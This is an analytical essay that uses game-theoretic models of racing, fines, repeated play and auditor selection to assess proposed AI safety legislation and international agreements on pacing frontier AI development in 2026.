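If developers choose how to act, an outsider is less of a threat to the agreement, because the fine keeps everyone else careful and there is no reason to expect the outsider to displace them. The outsider is still dangerous if a single careless system could cause a disaster. Each covered developer would also earn 1 rather than 0 against the outsider if it were free to race, so the covered developers will ask their government to repeal the law. A government that fears a rival state may well agree, in which case the fine has only moved the dilemma from companies to governments.

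Governments can put pressure on an outsider indirectly. A country that accounts for more than 40% of the outsider's sales could shut it out of that country's market and cut its earnings from 5 to below 3. Governments can also restrict the chips it needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei supports three bills aimed at slowing China's AI development. Under selection, such controls protect careful developers by slowing a careless competitor. But in a security dilemma, they could convince China that the United States wants permanent supremacy, which would make a mutual limit harder to negotiate. Anyone who favours both export controls and an agreement with China has to decide which effect is larger.

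### When the same rivals meet again

No regulator can fine a superpower, so an agreement between governments has to depend on what each can do to the other later. Suppose that after every round of the 5-3-1-0 game there is a chance *w* of another, and that each side will respond to any breach by racing for ever. Keeping the agreement earns 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total. Breaking it earns 5 once and 1 in each later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping it is worth more if

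*w* > (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2

The average number of rounds is 1/(1 − *w*), so the threat of retaliation works only if each side expects more than two rounds, including the present one. If a round is one generation of models and lasts six months, both sides must expect the race to continue for more than a year. The threat would therefore do little to deter a government that believes a decisive breakthrough is nine months away.

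Racing forever is a drastic response to a single breach. Copying the rival's last move is milder, but in this game it deters cheating only if *w* is above two thirds. Below that, a player does better by alternating between Unsafe and Safe than by cooperating.

Secrecy raises the threshold because a cheat whose breach stays hidden for *k* rounds earns 5 in each of them. The condition becomes *w*^*k* > 1/2, so when *w* is 0.8, the agreement holds if detection takes three rounds but not if it takes four. Better monitoring can therefore make an agreement hold without changing the penalty, which is also why transparency about conduct helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

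The threshold of one half also holds under selection, but the retaliators must be numerous enough at the start. If *w* is 0.75, the average is four rounds. Two developers that retaliate against Unsafe play but otherwise stay Safe earn 12 each. When a permanently Unsafe developer meets a retaliator, it earns 8 and the retaliator earns 3. Two permanently Unsafe developers earn 4 each. These payoffs make a stag hunt, in which the retaliators spread only once they make up a fifth of the industry. If *w* is 0.9, about 6% is enough.

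Repeated play handles outsiders better than a fine does. An Unsafe newcomer that has signed nothing earns 8 from each retaliator, while the retaliators earn 12 from each other, so the newcomer falls behind. But in the model, a developer can race against one rival and stay careful with the rest, whereas a real company cannot skip its safety tests for only one competitor. If five developers respond to a sixth by racing, they abandon restraint among themselves and add to the danger they were trying to prevent. Governments and companies therefore need punishments that hurt the offender without making AI less safe, such as withholding chips, customers or research.

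### Can rules defeat an evolutionary trap?

Wilberg, who reads Alexander's Moloch as an evolutionary prisoner's dilemma, is pessimistic about the usual remedies. Persuading more people to cooperate only postpones the cooperators' decline. Changing the payoffs could work in theory, but Wilberg argues that they would have to change across the whole system at once. A disarmament treaty between two countries or better governance at one AI laboratory would not be enough. Wilberg considers such a system-wide change no more realistic than persuading everyone to cooperate.

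The fine is a counterexample to the strong version of this claim, because an expected fine above 2 makes Safe spread from any mixed starting point even though the underlying process is still selection. The regulator also only has to cover the developers who compete for the same customers, investors and staff, rather than change civilisation as a whole. For example, a rule on fishing can save a fishery while countries elsewhere continue an arms race.

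Wilberg is right about partial coverage, however. A law that binds one laboratory, or all the laboratories in one country, changes the behaviour of those it covers, while careless laboratories elsewhere keep growing at the same rate. If AI developers are under strong selection, bringing the last competitor into an agreement therefore matters more than raising the penalties for those already in it.

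Wilberg has more hope for changes in how often competitors meet and whom they deal with. The calculation above supports one such change, repetition. But repetition also works by changing the payoffs, which go from 5, 3, 1 and 0 to 8, 12, 4 and 3 over the whole relationship. Institutions that keep rivals in contact and rules that punish carelessness both change payoffs. Wilberg accepts that rewards and penalties can help, and favours those that make cooperative organisations grow faster than their rivals.

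Partner choice can also reverse the decline. Suppose developers deal with companies as well as compete with them, and each has a chance *r* of choosing a partner of its own kind. Otherwise it meets one at random. In the 5-3-1-0 game, Safe developers then earn

3*r* + 3(1 − *r*)*x*

and Unsafe ones earn

1 + 4(1 − *r*)*x*

When Safe is rare, it spreads if *r* is above one third, and it takes over completely if *r* is above one half. Between those values, the industry settles into a mixture. For example, a third of developers end up Safe when *r* is 0.4.

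A hospital or a cloud computing company can choose careful partners only if it knows which ones are careful. Reputation can tell it this, and audits and published safety records could help even without fines. Customers also need at least one careful company to choose, which they lack if two companies supply the whole market and both are careless.

Network structure does less to support cooperation in frontier AI. When each member of a network copies and competes only with its neighbours, careful members can form clusters, and those inside a cluster have no careless neighbours. One common rule of thumb is that cooperation spreads if the benefit to a neighbour, divided by the giver's loss, exceeds the number of neighbours. If six developers all compete with each other, each has five neighbours, so the benefit would have to be more than five times the loss. Even this is too optimistic, because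 the rule assumes a population much larger than any one neighbourhood, and when all developers are neighbours, careful ones can't form a cluster out of reach of careless ones.

A more basic objection to relying on partner choice is that an AI catastrophe could harm people everywhere, including those who deal only with safe companies. A country that bans careless AI from its hospitals would still suffer if a careless developer elsewhere lost control of a system that spread across the internet. Wilberg accepts that the objection is fair and that partner choice has weaker effects when many people share the result, though it still has some.

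Partner choice favours careful developers only to the extent that their partners get something that others don't. Preventing a global disaster benefits a careless rival as much as a loyal customer, so it gives nobody a reason to choose the careful developer. An alliance of careful developers or governments could create that reason by sharing chips, security research and public contracts only with those who also accept limits on dangerous systems.

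Even then, raising the careful developers' share of the market may not prevent the disaster. If one careless developer is enough to cause it, a market that is 95% careful may be little safer than one that is 80% careful, so someone still has to be able to stop the last careless developer.

### Who checks, and who pays them

Inspectors can miss careless developers and wrongly accuse careful ones. If they catch a careless developer with probability *q* and accuse a careful one with probability *f*, carelessness raises a developer's expected fine by only (*q* − *f*) times the fine. With a 50% chance of catching carelessness and no false accusations, the fine in the 5-3-1-0 game has to exceed 4. If there is also a 10% chance of a false accusation, it has to exceed 5. If inspectors accuse careful and careless developers equally often, fines of any size have no effect on behaviour.

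Evaluators who work inside the companies should raise *q*, and Amodei has compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are there because governments require it and can impose severe fines. He expects that evaluators without that backing would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. He also asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator with the same skills who worked in the same office for a fifth of that salary would eventually apply for a job there.

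Karpf worries that evaluators who hope for a job may choose to go easy on a future employer. Selection could produce the same result even with honest evaluators. Suppose some auditors are strict by temperament and others lenient, and each company hires its own, as the White House Accord allows. The strict auditors lose clients to the lenient ones, so after some years most audits are lenient, even though no auditor has ever changed a finding to please anyone. Better pay would not fix this, but having a regulator assign auditors to companies and pay them from a levy would.

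A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund made a similar argument in a September letter to Senate leaders, which ARI (2026) published. The signatories welcomed the companies' voluntary steps but wrote that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory, independent audits.

Monitoring between countries has barely started. Amodei says the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not show how fast either was training its next model.

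### Three bills, five principles and a compact

By December 2026 there were several proposals to make restraint compulsory, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

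Amodei's essay of 30 November proposes five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a much more capable model can help improve the next one, and capability thresholds that a model may pass only if its safety has kept up. On the same day, Britain announced that it would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

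| Proposal | What someone would monitor | Who would be covered | What would happen to violators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act | Models before internal or outside use, growth in capabilities, human oversight | Frontier developers | Civil penalties, blocked releases, emergency halts, liability to third parties |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models before release | Developers of advanced models | No release without approval |
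| FRONTIER Act, revised | Advanced models, without binding federal safety standards | Developers of advanced models | The government could block dangerous models |
| Amodei's principles | Risks from the start of training, safety at each capability threshold, use of new models in AI research | Companies at or near the frontier | Blocked releases or training runs, with existing liability kept |
| Manchester Compact | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, beneficial use | Countries that agree to it | No penalty among the announced subjects |

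Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. If companies can choose among those organisations, those two bills would be more exposed to the drift towards lenient auditors.

The proposals also differ in when a check happens. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act requires approval to release a model. But Amodei worries most about an earlier stage, when a developer uses an unreleased model to build its successor. A developer could obey a rule on releases and still race in private. The Straits Times reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, so much of the race may already be happening where a release rule does not apply. The SAFE AI Act and Amodei's principles both cover internal use.

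Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with speed. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop new models. The center could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

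Judged by the fine calculation, the power to block a model is the strongest penalty in any of these proposals. Under Amodei's principles, an agency could stop a training run even if there were no imminent risk, which Parekh calls the most far-reaching idea in the essay. The SAFE AI Act adds civil penalties, which would deter little unless they reached billions of dollars. It also makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability has the advantage of growing with the harm, but it fails for the largest disasters, where the damage would exceed everything the company owned or no court would be left to award compensation. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting regulation in addition to liability, "not either alone", and agrees that liability is not enough by itself.

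The SAFE AI Act's timing is a weakness under both accounts. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. Selection would continue unchanged in the meantime. Far-sighted developers might speed up, because they would keep any lead they gained before the limits applied. A rule that took account of progress since Congress passed it would remove that incentive.

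All three bills also leave the outsider problem mostly unsolved. An American law can fully control American developers, but it can affect a Chinese developer only through its business in the United States or its need for American technology. Someone who sees the race as a stag hunt need not be too discouraged. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's long-term plan had put international coordination first. A government that can inspect and stop its own companies has something to offer in a negotiation, because its promise to hold back would no longer depend on what those companies decide. On the selection account, a domestic law provides extra time, and how much depends on how far behind the outsiders are and how fast they are growing.

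The Manchester Compact, by contrast, could cover nearly all frontier developers because the G20 includes both the United States and China, but it has no announced means of punishing anyone. In a stag hunt, though not in a prisoner's dilemma, a shared statement might still help governments expect restraint from each other, especially if the independent checks produced evidence they trusted. Under the selection account, the Compact would matter only once it led countries to adopt rules that slowed careless developers.

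Rules can also spread between states and countries, as Wilberg hopes. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and neither of the other two bills would override stronger state laws. Amodei likewise wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and he intends his principles for states and other countries as well as for Congress. States have a reason to copy a law that works without driving business away, but they may copy weaker laws instead if developers can escape a strict one by moving. A law that covers any model sold or used in a state is harder to escape than one that covers only developers with offices there.

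### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Any rule that keeps out careless newcomers may also keep out careful ones. Karpf argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race at the time, and that Amodei wants the government to make everyone do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf does not doubt that Amodei's fears are sincere, but thinks the industry should not design its own regulation.

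Anthropic gave the critics more evidence in October, when Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks instead criticized the draft as too broad, because it treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier system and so would eventually cover much smaller companies.

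Amodei's November principles partly answer this criticism, because a company that wanted only to regulate itself would not ask for an agency with the power to stop its training runs. OpenAI's essay of the same day names no government role or means of enforcement, according to Parekh. But a company can ask for strict rules in an essay while seeking weaker ones in private, so its lobbying over the bills will be better evidence of what it wants.

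Rules that require audits and paperwork protect the leaders, because compliance costs a large company much the same as a small one. If compliance costs 0.5, a developer that earns 3 loses a sixth of its income, while a startup that earns 0.6 loses five sixths. On the selection account, such rules favour large developers whether or not they are cautious. A waiting period or a capability threshold holds back the leader, which reaches it first and has to stop while the others catch up. Such a rule protects the leader only if the leader finds out how to satisfy the regulator and keeps the method secret. A law could prevent that by requiring developers to share the safety methods that got their models approved.

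In June, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), proposed an extreme version of this idea: whichever laboratory has the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it. Howard opposes slowing AI's self-improvement, and was arguing that a company that does want to slow it should start with itself. His rule would not protect incumbents. But he was wrong to say that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, since a rival could use the top model to build a better one. The rule would also narrow the gap between the leading developers, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that a race is most dangerous when they are nearly level.

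Exempting small companies is the usual way to protect newcomers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act set requirements according to a developer's size, and Amodei would cover only companies at or near the frontier. The drawback, as the outsider calculation shows, is that an exempt company that skips precautions can grow faster than those that must take them, and investors who want to avoid the rules can fund exempt companies.

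A better exemption would depend on what a company's models can do rather than on its size or age. A startup would not have to comply while its products were harmless, but it would be covered from the day it built a dangerous system, even if it had only ten employees. The threshold would also have to stay fixed as the leaders advanced. If the law covered only models near the frontier, a model dangerous enough to need a licence in 2027 could be exempt by 2029 only because better ones existed. Public funding for the required tests would remove most of the advantage that large companies get from fixed costs.
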